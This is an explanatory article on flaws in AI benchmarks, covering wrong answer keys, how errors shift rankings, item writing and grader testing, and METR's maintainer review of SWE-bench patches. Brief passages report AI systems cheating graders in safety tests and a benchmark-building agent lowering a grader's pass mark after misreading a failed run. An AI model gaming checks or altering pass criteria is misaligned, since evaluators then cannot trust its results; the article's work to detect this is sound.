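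By far the most common problem with faulty answers was that they were incorrect. For example, one question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second decides how much of it to accept. It asked for the acceptance rate when both models are the same. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between computer operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

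Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The "edited items" are those whose question or answer they changed, not just the explanation.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Edited items, before | Edited items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
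| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The two sets of gains are consistent if about a quarter of the items were edited. For Gemini 3 Pro, a gain of 29.9 points on 26% of the items would add 7.8 points to the overall score.

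The gains on the edited items may exaggerate how much a typical fault lowers scores. After the repairs, every model did better on these items than on the corrected benchmark as a whole, which would be unlikely if faults were equally common in easy and hard questions. Reviewers notice a wrong key more readily when several models reach the right answer, so the repaired items probably include a larger share of questions that models can solve. Some repairs may also have made a question easier by clarifying it. The corrected scores are still provisional because 689 items remain unsettled.

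Wrong keys also distort measures of *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives a correct answer with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident if the key is wrong. On the edited items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, with no change to the model.

### Wrong keys in MMLU

Researchers have had years to find the errors in MMLU, which is much older and easier than HLE, and they are still finding more. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study published on 1 December by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for questions where all twelve chose the same answer and it differed from the key.

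Of the 69 such questions, 63 had a wrong key and six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the errors, so 29 were new.

One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone in the US buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

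Agreement between models on an answer that the key marks wrong is strong evidence of a faulty question or key, but it isn't proof, because models make many of the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were both wrong about a question with an image, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), a study of 37 models, found seven MMLU-Pro questions where at least 36 models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. The question or key was at fault in six. But for most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the key was right.

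Looking for unanimous disagreement with the key also misses many errors. Yue and Vance's comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all twelve models chose the same answer, different from the original key, in only 34 of those cases.

### When rankings survive

People usually defend an imperfect benchmark by arguing that it is mostly used to find out which system is better, and that broken items hurt every system. The evidence partly supports this. FrontierMath's rankings stayed similar even though Epoch AI changed or removed 42% of the problems, and none of the seven models on HLE overtook another on the full set.

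The score formula shows when to expect this. For two systems, the gap is

(1 − *b*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *b*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

If both systems pass broken items equally often, the second term is zero, so the gap shrinks but the better system stays ahead. The 63 wrong MMLU keys are the simplest case. All twelve models lost the same questions, which lowered each model's score by about 1.2 points, so these errors could not have changed the ranking.

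Errors on which the models disagree are more dangerous, because the second term is no longer zero. If 30% of items are broken, a 20-point difference in pass rates on those items moves the overall gap by 6 points. The system with the lower pass rate on the broken items would need to score almost 9 points higher on the sound items to offset this.

Before the HLE repairs, pass rates on the edited items ranged from 7.9% to 20.0%. GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on these items after the repairs. On the full set, DeepSeek-V3.2 remained sixth, but its gap to Gemini 3 Pro fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. If the errors had affected all systems equally, the repairs would have widened this gap.

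When models have similar scores, their ranking depends on the questions that some get right and others get wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models on medical benchmarks and reviews the disputed questions. The review judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed, but those questions could not affect the ranking. It raised the same doubts about 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. No independent clinicians checked the review, but if it is roughly right, about one in seven of the questions that separate the leading models is unreliable.

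A stable ranking is most believable when the gaps between systems are wide. If two systems are a point or two apart on a benchmark with known faults, an evaluator should compare them again on the sound items alone.

### Decisions that use the score itself

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how capable the best system is. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions about releasing models, including those made under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Such decisions often depend on whether a model can do something dangerous at all, rather than whether it does it better than a rival.

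Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks. If 15% of the tasks are unsolvable, a model that solves 90% of the rest scores 76.5% and stays below the threshold. A false rejection is usually the less harmful error, but in a test for dangerous abilities it can make a model look safer than it is.

Weak tests can also inflate a score. If any answer passes the tests on 20% of a benchmark's items, a system that solves 75% of the rest scores 80%. A company that relies on this figure may give the system work it can't do.

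Forecasts are also vulnerable to faulty problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled all the available runs on 290 private problems from Tiers 1–3. At least one model had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that repeated runs would raise this to no more than 70%. At the time, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. To be cautious, it assumed that 10% had errors and concluded that 20% were probably out of reach for current models.

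The audit undermined that split between errors and real difficulty. If about 42% of the problems had serious errors, those errors could account for the entire unsolved 30%. Only about 58% of the problems would then be sound, hardly more than the 57% that models had already solved. So by October 2025, models had either solved nearly every sound problem or passed some of the faulty ones. Either way, the unsolved problems were poor evidence of what the models could not do.

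Correcting a benchmark also makes it harder to track progress over time. The best single run in October 2025 scored 29%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% eight months later. Part of that rise comes from better models and part from corrected problems. To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to run an older model on the corrected version or the new model on the original.

### Ambiguity on purpose

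Some unclear instructions are useful in a benchmark. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Send the report to Sam", and the address book lists two Sams. If the designer added the second Sam deliberately, the item can test whether the agent asks which one is meant rather than risk sending a confidential report to the wrong person. But if the designer overlooked the second Sam and the grader accepts only the first, the item is broken, and an agent that guesses will pass about half the time.

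The deliberate version needs someone to answer the agent's question. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. The designer can tell this simulated user which Sam is the right one and instruct it to reveal that only if the agent asks. The grader should then check both that the report reached the right person and that the agent asked first. Without the second check, an agent that guesses correctly would pass.

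An agent could also do well on such items by asking about everything. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. Testing only questions that need a search would have encouraged Claude to search for almost everything, so the team added questions Claude should answer from what it already knows. Similarly, a benchmark with two Sams in some address books also needs items with only one Sam, where an agent loses marks if it stops to ask.

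When a benchmark allows only one response and an item leaves out necessary information, the grader has to accept a request for that information as correct. Otherwise, a model loses credit for good judgment, as happened when GPT-5 pointed out missing information in Omni-MATH problems.

The agent can fill other gaps without asking, by looking around the project. If every date in the project uses the same format, an instruction to add a date doesn't need to specify the format. A hidden test may fairly require that format, but not a function name that appears nowhere in the project.

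Some designers go further and leave real choices to the system. Snorkel AI describes a benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, in which some tasks ask for a new feature without fully specifying it, as a colleague might. Fixed tests would reject many good designs, so a second AI agent follows instructions from experts and writes tests to suit each solution. This avoids penalising a system for an unexpected function name. But two systems may then face different tests on the same item, and a weak test for one of them creates a new grading error. Evaluators therefore need to check these tests as carefully as an answer key.

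## Writing and screening an item before it is used

A programmer whose manager asks for "a script that reports the busiest hour in this server log" can ask about anything unclear. A system taking a benchmark usually can't, so the item's writer has to settle in advance every detail that grading depends on.

A web server typically records each request on one line:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [14/Mar/2026:14:40:05 +0530] "GET /index.html HTTP/1.1" 200 5120
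```

This line gives the visitor's address, the local time and how far it is ahead of universal time (UTC), the page, a code for success or failure, and the number of bytes sent.

### What the request leaves open

With such a log in front of them, two good programmers could write scripts that report different hours. The request doesn't settle:

- whether "busiest" means the most requests or the most bytes
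- whether failed requests count
- which time zone to use
- whether an hour runs from 14:00 to 14:59 or can be any 60 minutes, and whether to add up the same hour on different days
- what to report if two hours tie
- where to save the script and how the grader will run it
- what the output should look like

A version that settles them can still be short:

> `/app/access.log` is a web server log. Write an executable script, `/app/busiest`, that takes the path of a log in this format and prints the UTC clock hour with the most requests, in the form `2025-01-31T18:00`. Count failed requests too. If hours tie, print the earliest.

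The required format includes the date, which rules out adding up counts for the same hour across days. The instructions don't mention a programming language, a library or a way of counting, because grading doesn't depend on any of them.

Bercovich (2026), who has written and reviewed items for Terminal-Bench since August 2025, gives similar advice in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. Item writers should describe the result they want and leave the steps to the agent, and anything that meets the instructions should also pass the tests. Bercovich thinks most people write items as if they were prompts, with repetition and hints that help a model succeed, when an item should test whether it can. The most common fault in submitted items is wordy instructions written by a language model. Bercovich favors brevity because every extra word may add an ambiguity or a requirement that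 the tests miss.

Bercovich also warns against "clerical" difficulty, which an item can avoid by asking for one short line of output. If the log item instead asked for a nested data file with twelve fields, many systems would fail because they misplaced a bracket or wrote a dollar sign before a number. Those failures would be weak evidence of whether the systems could analyse a log.

Authors can catch many gaps in an item before they build it. METR's *Specification*, a page in its guide for item writers, suggests writing down what the item tests, what files and outside resources the agent has, the prompt, the steps a solution needs, the scoring, and how long a person would take. METR asked authors to submit this outline for feedback so that design problems came up before anyone had spent much time on the code.

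### The tests in words

The grader runs the script on five logs and passes it only if it prints the right hour for each. The system has access to only the first log.

1. The supplied log has several thousand lines and one clear winner.
2. In the second log, one hour has the most requests, but another has a few huge downloads and therefore the most bytes.
3. In the third, the right hour wins only if failed requests count.
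4. In the fourth, two hours tie.
5. In the fifth, the server's clock is five and a half hours ahead of UTC.

The fifth log catches scripts that count requests by local hour and then convert the busiest hour to UTC, a mistake that is easy to miss. Suppose the log has five requests, at 14:10, 14:20, 14:40, 14:50 and 15:10 local time. In UTC these are 08:40, 08:50, 09:10, 09:20 and 09:40, so the busiest hour starts at 09:00, with three requests. A script that makes the mistake finds four requests in the local hour starting at 14:00, converts that to 08:30 and reports the wrong hour.

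Each hidden log tests something that the instructions state. The supplied log should also contain some lines with the +0530 offset, so that a careful system can see that it has to handle them. A script that simply printed the answer for the supplied log would fail on the four extra logs. Bercovich recommends testing on examples beyond the one the agent has, and finds that a task asking for software that produces an answer is often easier to verify than one asking for the answer itself.

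None of the tests inspects the script's code. Bercovich has seen tests that checked whether an agent had installed Pandas, a popular data library, when the instructions never asked for it. Another item required an agent to set file permissions to restrict certain operations to certain users. One set of tests tried the operations as different users. A second set checked the permission settings directly, so it could reject settings that worked.

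### Four submissions to try first

Before any AI system attempts the item, the author can run four submissions through the grader.

The *reference solution* has to pass. For the log item, this might be a short Python program that converts each time to UTC and keeps a count for each hour. Anthropic recommends one for every item because it proves that the item is solvable and that the graders are set up correctly. According to *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, in the documentation for the agent benchmark framework Harbor, each item must include a solution script, which Harbor can run in the item's own environment. Harbor copies the tests in only at run time, which helps authors avoid leaving them where the agent can read them.

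A reference solution can pass every test even when the item is faulty. Suppose the author knows a monitoring program contacts this server every few seconds, and the reference script leaves out those requests, though the instructions don't say to. If the author also used the script to work out the expected answers, the script will pass and a system that follows the instructions will fail. Bercovich looks for this when reviewing items. A good reference solution includes the steps for investigating the problem, using commands an agent could also use, and one that omits those steps may depend on something only the author knows.

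One successful run is also not enough when results vary. Bercovich wrote an item that asks an agent to train a model of word meanings, in which "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should be close to "king". In 25 runs, "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the closest words. A test that required a top-ten rank would have failed some of these runs.

An item's designer has to check that an empty submission fails. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline items in τ-bench, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. In the items the do-nothing agent passed, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The grader needed a second check, for example that the agent had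 told the customer why the change wasn't possible.

For the log item, the author should test the grader with a missing script, a script that prints nothing, and one that prints every hour in the log. The last would pass if the grader only searched the output for the right hour. An agent could pass some τ-bench items in the same way, by printing the whole database.

A *second correct solution, built differently*, has to pass. Here it could be a shell script that rewrites each time in UTC, sorts the lines and counts repeats. If the author's grader starts every submission with `python3`, the reference solution will run but the shell script will crash, even though the instructions allow any language. The best person to write this second solution is someone who has seen only the instructions, because the author is likely to repeat the same assumptions.

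Finally, a *plausible wrong solution* has to fail. The script that counts by local hour is a good one to try because a competent programmer could easily write it. It would have passed if the author had tested only logs from a server set to UTC. Whenever a wrong solution passes, the author can add a log that makes it fail.

METR's *Quality Assurance* recommends a similar routine for items already supported by evidence, such as homework that the item's author once completed. The author submits an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and confirms that each gets the expected score. METR's earlier call for items, *Bounty*, which it marked as out of date in March 2024, asked for at least five sample submissions of varying quality. Partly correct submissions matter most for items with partial credit, because a grader could score the best and worst submissions correctly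 but still misgrade those in between.

### Faults in published benchmarks

The τ-bench result comes from a wider review by Zhu and colleagues, who wrote a checklist for benchmarks that test agents and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had problems with their items, so that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. Seven had graders whose verdicts didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. All ten had gaps in how they reported results, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

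KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors, shows how a large number of tests can still miss incorrect programs. The grader ran each program on random numbers but never changed the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The log item would have the same problem if its hidden logs were a thousand random samples from one server in one time zone.

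Items can also break after they pass every check. In OSWorld's web browser section, 13 of 46 items no longer worked because live websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Zhu and colleagues advise authors to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark. Rerunning the reference solutions before each evaluation would catch many such changes.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that several of them had helped build, and removed about 33 points of overestimation. One of the graders looked for a particular command in the database's log without checking that the command had run.

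### Whether two experts would agree

All four submissions depend on the author's idea of what is correct. Anthropic considers an item good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a response. To check this, the author gives both experts the instructions and a set of responses, but not the tests or the reference solution, and has them mark each response separately. The original request about the busiest hour would do badly on this check, because one expert might reasonably pass a script that counts bytes and the other might reasonably fail it.

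Suppose that two experts judge 100 scripts:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Expert A fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 85 scripts, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. If A passed 60% of the scripts at random and B passed 65%, both would pass a script 39% of the time (0.60 × 0.65) and both would fail it 14% of the time (0.40 × 0.35). They would therefore agree on 53% of the scripts without looking at them. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the experts cover:

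κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb counts 0.68 as substantial agreement, but that level is not very good for an item graded pass or fail. Whether the grader passes or fails each of the 15 disputed scripts, one of the experts will think the grade is wrong.

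A low value usually means the instructions allow two readings, and the disputed responses show where. If 12 of the 15 scripts count by local hour, the author can fix most of the problem by adding "UTC" to the instructions. If the experts agree as soon as they talk because one of them had overlooked a bug, the wording may be fine. If they understand the item the same way but still disagree about what counts as good, the item probably needs narrower criteria or isn't suited to a single pass-or-fail verdict.

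Kappa can also be low because nearly all the responses are alike. If both experts grade the same 100 responses, both pass 94, and each fails three that the other passes, they agree 94% of the time but kappa is about −0.03. The set therefore needs a fair number of wrong responses. It also needs to be large, because even with 100 responses the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.68 runs from about 0.53 to 0.83.

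The tests can disagree with the experts even when the experts agree with each other, so the author should run the tests on the 85 scripts with an agreed verdict and investigate every mismatch. If the tests reject a script that both experts pass, that is a false rejection, which running the reference solution would not have revealed.

### A person attempts the item

METR has someone attempt the item from the beginning, because experts who judge finished scripts may not notice that a log file is missing or that the environment lacks a tool the agent needs. This person can't have written the item or know anything about the solution beyond what the prompt says. They should be fairly skilled, which for software means at least a few years of programming. They work with the resources the agent will have and record their progress about every half hour. METR encourages them to use AI tools, as long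 as they note which ones and make sure the tools won't train on the item.

The time log helps the author set the difficulty and decide whether the scoring is sensible. METR allows a shorter check for items that take too long to attempt in full. The tester reads the instructions, looks through the files and tools, notes anything confusing or missing, and describes how they would approach the problem. The author can then give hints or partial solutions so the tester gets through the rest faster.

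METR explained in its earlier call for items why it required so much checking. An agent might succeed or fail because of a bug in the scoring, a missing file, a misleading instruction, an accidental shortcut or an answer it had memorised. METR expected quality assurance to be a substantial part of the total work. It also strongly preferred having a person score with a reliable rubric over using an unreliable automatic scorer, so an author who can't make the tests work can write a rubric instead. METR no longer accepts submissions, but the procedure can be used without the payments it offered.

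### Trying the item on models

Models can attempt an item many more times than people can. When it is unclear whether a failure is genuine, Bercovich advises running five trials and checking what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening files in an interactive text editor that it couldn't operate, and got stuck. That is a real weakness in the system, since the item allowed other ways to edit the files. If all five trials had saved a script in a sensible place that the grader didn't check, the item would be at fault.

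*Items that no system passes* need the closest reading. In Anthropic's experience, an item is usually broken if a leading model fails it in all of many trials, such as 100. Five straight failures are much weaker evidence, because a system that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). After 100 straight failures, a true success rate above 3% is unlikely.

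The author should also check that the system being tested actually ran. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's own code. During development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on one benchmark because the model's name had been entered incorrectly. The agent took this for low ability and lowered the grader's pass mark from 80 to 60. The researchers had to withdraw the benchmark's approval, and afterwards required a check that each run had worked properly before anyone interpreted its score.

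A zero pass rate is a reason to investigate an item, not to delete it. If the reference solution doesn't depend on anything missing from the instructions, and a person has solved the item under the same conditions, the item is probably just hard. Deleting every item that current models fail leaves a benchmark with little room to measure improvement.

*Items on which strong models agree with each other but not with the key* are worth rechecking. If systems from three companies all report 09:00 for the fifth log and the author's answer is 08:00, the author probably counted by local hour. As in the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, models can flag suspect items, but a person has to decide whether the models or the key is right.

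Unexpected successes are just as informative. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking early trials for outliers, such as agents that fail the easy items or pass only the hard ones, because these may point to a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents passed one type of attack every time because of a fault in the environment. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers fixed it.

Some systems pass graders without doing the work. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates from the same tests of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Item writers therefore need to read some successful attempts as well as failed ones, preferably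 from several systems.

### Screening without labels for each item

Reading attempts takes time, and a company that wants a benchmark for each of its teams may have hundreds of items to screen. Benchmark Factory replaces some of this work with checks on the benchmark as a whole. Each item starts from a change that Meta's programmers made to their code. The system being tested gets the title and summary of the change and must write its own version. For the five benchmarks in the study, GPT-5.5 scored each result from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the original change.

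The agent that builds the benchmark runs several models of known relative strength on the items. It accepts the benchmark only if clearly stronger models have a pass rate at least five percentage points higher than weaker ones, and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the items. Otherwise it revises the benchmark, preferably by choosing different code changes. A person reviews every benchmark the agent accepts.

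These checks reject some bad benchmarks. One built from tiny code changes failed because every model passed more than 90% of the items. But a benchmark can rank models correctly with a poor grader. Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that read only the agent's account of its work and never the code, and its average scores still ranked the models in the expected order. It failed the checks only because it passed at least 90% of every model's attempts.

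Three engineers reviewed a random sample of 30 items, one engineer per item. They rated 15 items good, nine acceptable and six poor. Of the 58 grader verdicts they checked, they judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five wrong verdicts were false rejections. In each, the grader marked the system down for not matching details of the original change that the description left out, such as the permitted values for a setting. Most of the arguable verdicts followed the same pattern.

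The sample is small, and with only one engineer per item, nobody can calculate kappa. The engineers also saw the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Even so, all five errors had the same cause, which suggests that an author's time is best spent addressing it.

Comparing strong and weak models doesn't reveal this fault if it lowers every model's score equally. Submitting the original change or an edit that only adds a comment doesn't reveal it either. On 142 items, the grader passed every original change and none of the comment-only edits. Submissions with only half of the original change passed between 8% and 28% of the time. The original change already includes every detail the grader checks, so it can't expose one that is missing from the description. A second correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the description, can expose it.

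## What is left out when only easily graded tasks are chosen

The item about the busiest hour in a server log became gradable once its writer settled the time zone, the output format and how to handle ties. A programmer at work might have to settle these alone, perhaps by finding out that the manager needs local time to schedule a nightly restart. Many requests never become that precise. If the manager asks why the website feels slow, the programmer has to decide what to measure, and colleagues judge the answer by reading it and asking questions.

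Critics of easily graded benchmarks object that they favour tasks with clear goals and short outputs, which much real work lacks. METR makes the same point about its own tasks, which it keeps self-contained and well specified to be fair to both people and AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. A two-hour task in METR's collection is one a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

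A simple formula shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose that a share *q* of a job consists of tasks with checkable results, and that a system succeeds on a share *a*₁ of those and *a*₂ of the rest. Its success rate on the whole job is *qa*₁ + (1 − *q*)*a*₂, but a benchmark made only of checkable tasks reports *a*₁, which is too high by

(1 − *q*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

Suppose half of a job is checkable, and a system succeeds on 90% of that half and 60% of the other. A benchmark that tests only the checkable half gives a score of 90%, but the system's success rate on the whole job is 75%. Adding more checkable items makes the 90% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 75%. The score matches the overall success rate only if the system does equally well on both halves, which a designer can't find out from the checkable half alone.

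### How published benchmarks score answers

A benchmark has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores support claims about the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most relied at least partly on exact matching.

| Scoring method | Benchmarks that use it | Benchmarks that use nothing else |
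|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a stored answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

Exact matching is sensible for questions with one short answer, and a realistic task can be easy to grade. One of the review's examples of a complete real-world task is writing a correct database query, which a program can check by running it. The review ends before most of the agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

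Reusing convenient material can narrow a benchmark in ways its designer didn't intend. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. About 27% of the benchmarks in the review drew at least some items from the data that was easiest to get.

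These figures show which methods are common, but not how much they miss. To measure that, someone has to grade the same responses twice, once automatically and once by the standard people use at work.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR did this for SWE-bench Verified in a study published in March 2026. The benchmark uses tests to judge whether a patch repairs the reported issue. In a real project, the *maintainers*, the programmers responsible for the code, decide whether to merge a patch into the official version. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 items.

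The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The agents used five models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

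Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The agents passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts (265 of 475), so the unadjusted gap means maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the patches that passed.

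METR repeated the comparison on several subsets. A positive number in the last column means the maintainers' scores rose more slowly from older to newer models than the automated scores did. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Gap in score (points) | Gap in yearly improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
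| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap in score appears in every row, but the gap in yearly improvement varies in size and even direction. METR treats the slower improvement as only weak evidence.

The 68% comes from just 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. The adjustment therefore adds some uncertainty that these standard errors leave out. Replacing 68% with either end of that interval would put the average gap at roughly 17 or 30 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

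### Why maintainers rejected working patches

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main types. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

A patch that passes the tests without fixing the issue is a false acceptance by the benchmark's own standard, and better tests could catch it. Accepting a working repair in clumsy code is not a grading error, because the task requires only a repair. To measure code quality, the designer has to add it to the instructions and the grader.

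The mix of objections changed as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Test results alone would show progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 but would leave out most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

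METR concludes from the study only that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues to the maintainers' satisfaction without further help. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, since better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. Newer models might also do better.

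METR made the study easier for the agents in one respect by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though real projects often require tests with a patch.

### One false rejection in 27 items

In its main calculation, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the benchmark's tests. It used the 31 failed patches to check this assumption. They covered 27 items, and a maintainer would accept a failed patch on only one of those items (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the same benchmark found overly strict or unannounced tests in more than half of the 138 items it examined.

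The two results are compatible because they come from different items. OpenAI chose items that a strong model did not solve consistently over repeated attempts, and broken items are concentrated in that group. METR's failed patches came from three projects and from several models, including older ones that often failed because their code was wrong.

METR and OpenAI also counted different things. OpenAI counted items whose tests could reject a correct repair, while METR counted patches that deserved merging but had been rejected by the tests. If a test requires an unstated function name and the agent's patch also has a bug, OpenAI counts the item as faulty, but METR doesn't count a false rejection. METR also wouldn't count a rejected patch that fixes the issue in clumsy code, because the maintainer would turn it down anyway.

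METR's result is good evidence that false rejections don't explain the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. But with only 27 items, the 95% interval around 3.7% reaches about 19%, so the result is poor evidence that the benchmark's tests are fair.

### Eighteen tasks from two libraries

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study published in August 2025, had a similar result. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source libraries. The issues had taken the original maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests, which the agent never saw, 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge.

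Four of the 15 submissions passed all the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a passing submission ready to merge, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken for the whole task. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it had not written the original code.

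Both libraries are large, and their maintainers have high standards for documentation and testing. A small company's internal script might need neither, so the passing submissions could have been good enough there without changes.

To compare the two ways of grading, METR had to choose issues that came with tests, and it acknowledges that these may be more clearly defined than most. The March study had the same restriction, because every SWE-bench item has tests. Both studies therefore measure what tests miss on tasks that suit testing, but not how agents do on work for which nobody could write a test.

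Some of the aspects of code quality that SWE-bench leaves out would be easy to grade. Software projects commonly use programs that check formatting, and other tools report how much of the code a set of tests runs. SWE-bench checks neither because it was designed to grade only whether the repair works. A designer who wants patches that maintainers would accept can state the project's formatting rules in the instructions and run its formatting checker along with the tests. A person would still have to read the patch to find other problems, such as code that is hard to follow.

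### The case for easy grading

Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind MMLU, and Thomas Woodside defend automatic grading in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which they drafted in 2022. They argue that if a benchmark needs people to judge every response, "there is not a well-formed idea of what performance actually is", which they consider a deeper problem than cost. They say the designer's main job is to turn a vague goal into a small, concrete problem that researchers can measure and improve on. People may help build the benchmark, but it should not need them to judge responses afterwards.

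Hendrycks and Woodside also think a benchmark should be able to detect an improvement of one percentage point, which usually takes at least a few thousand examples. Human review rarely reaches that scale. On the 95 items in METR's March study, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the study could detect a gap of 24 points but not separate two similar models. Researchers are also less willing to use a benchmark that needs human review, because the review is expensive and academics need ethics approval for it.

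The maintainers' behaviour gives this argument some support. They rejected about a third of patches that their own projects had accepted, so "good enough to merge" isn't a fixed standard. But their judgments weren't arbitrary, since they rated the human patches 90% of the way to ready on average, and most of the disagreement was about the last few changes. People can have a fairly clear idea of quality that nobody has managed to write as a program.

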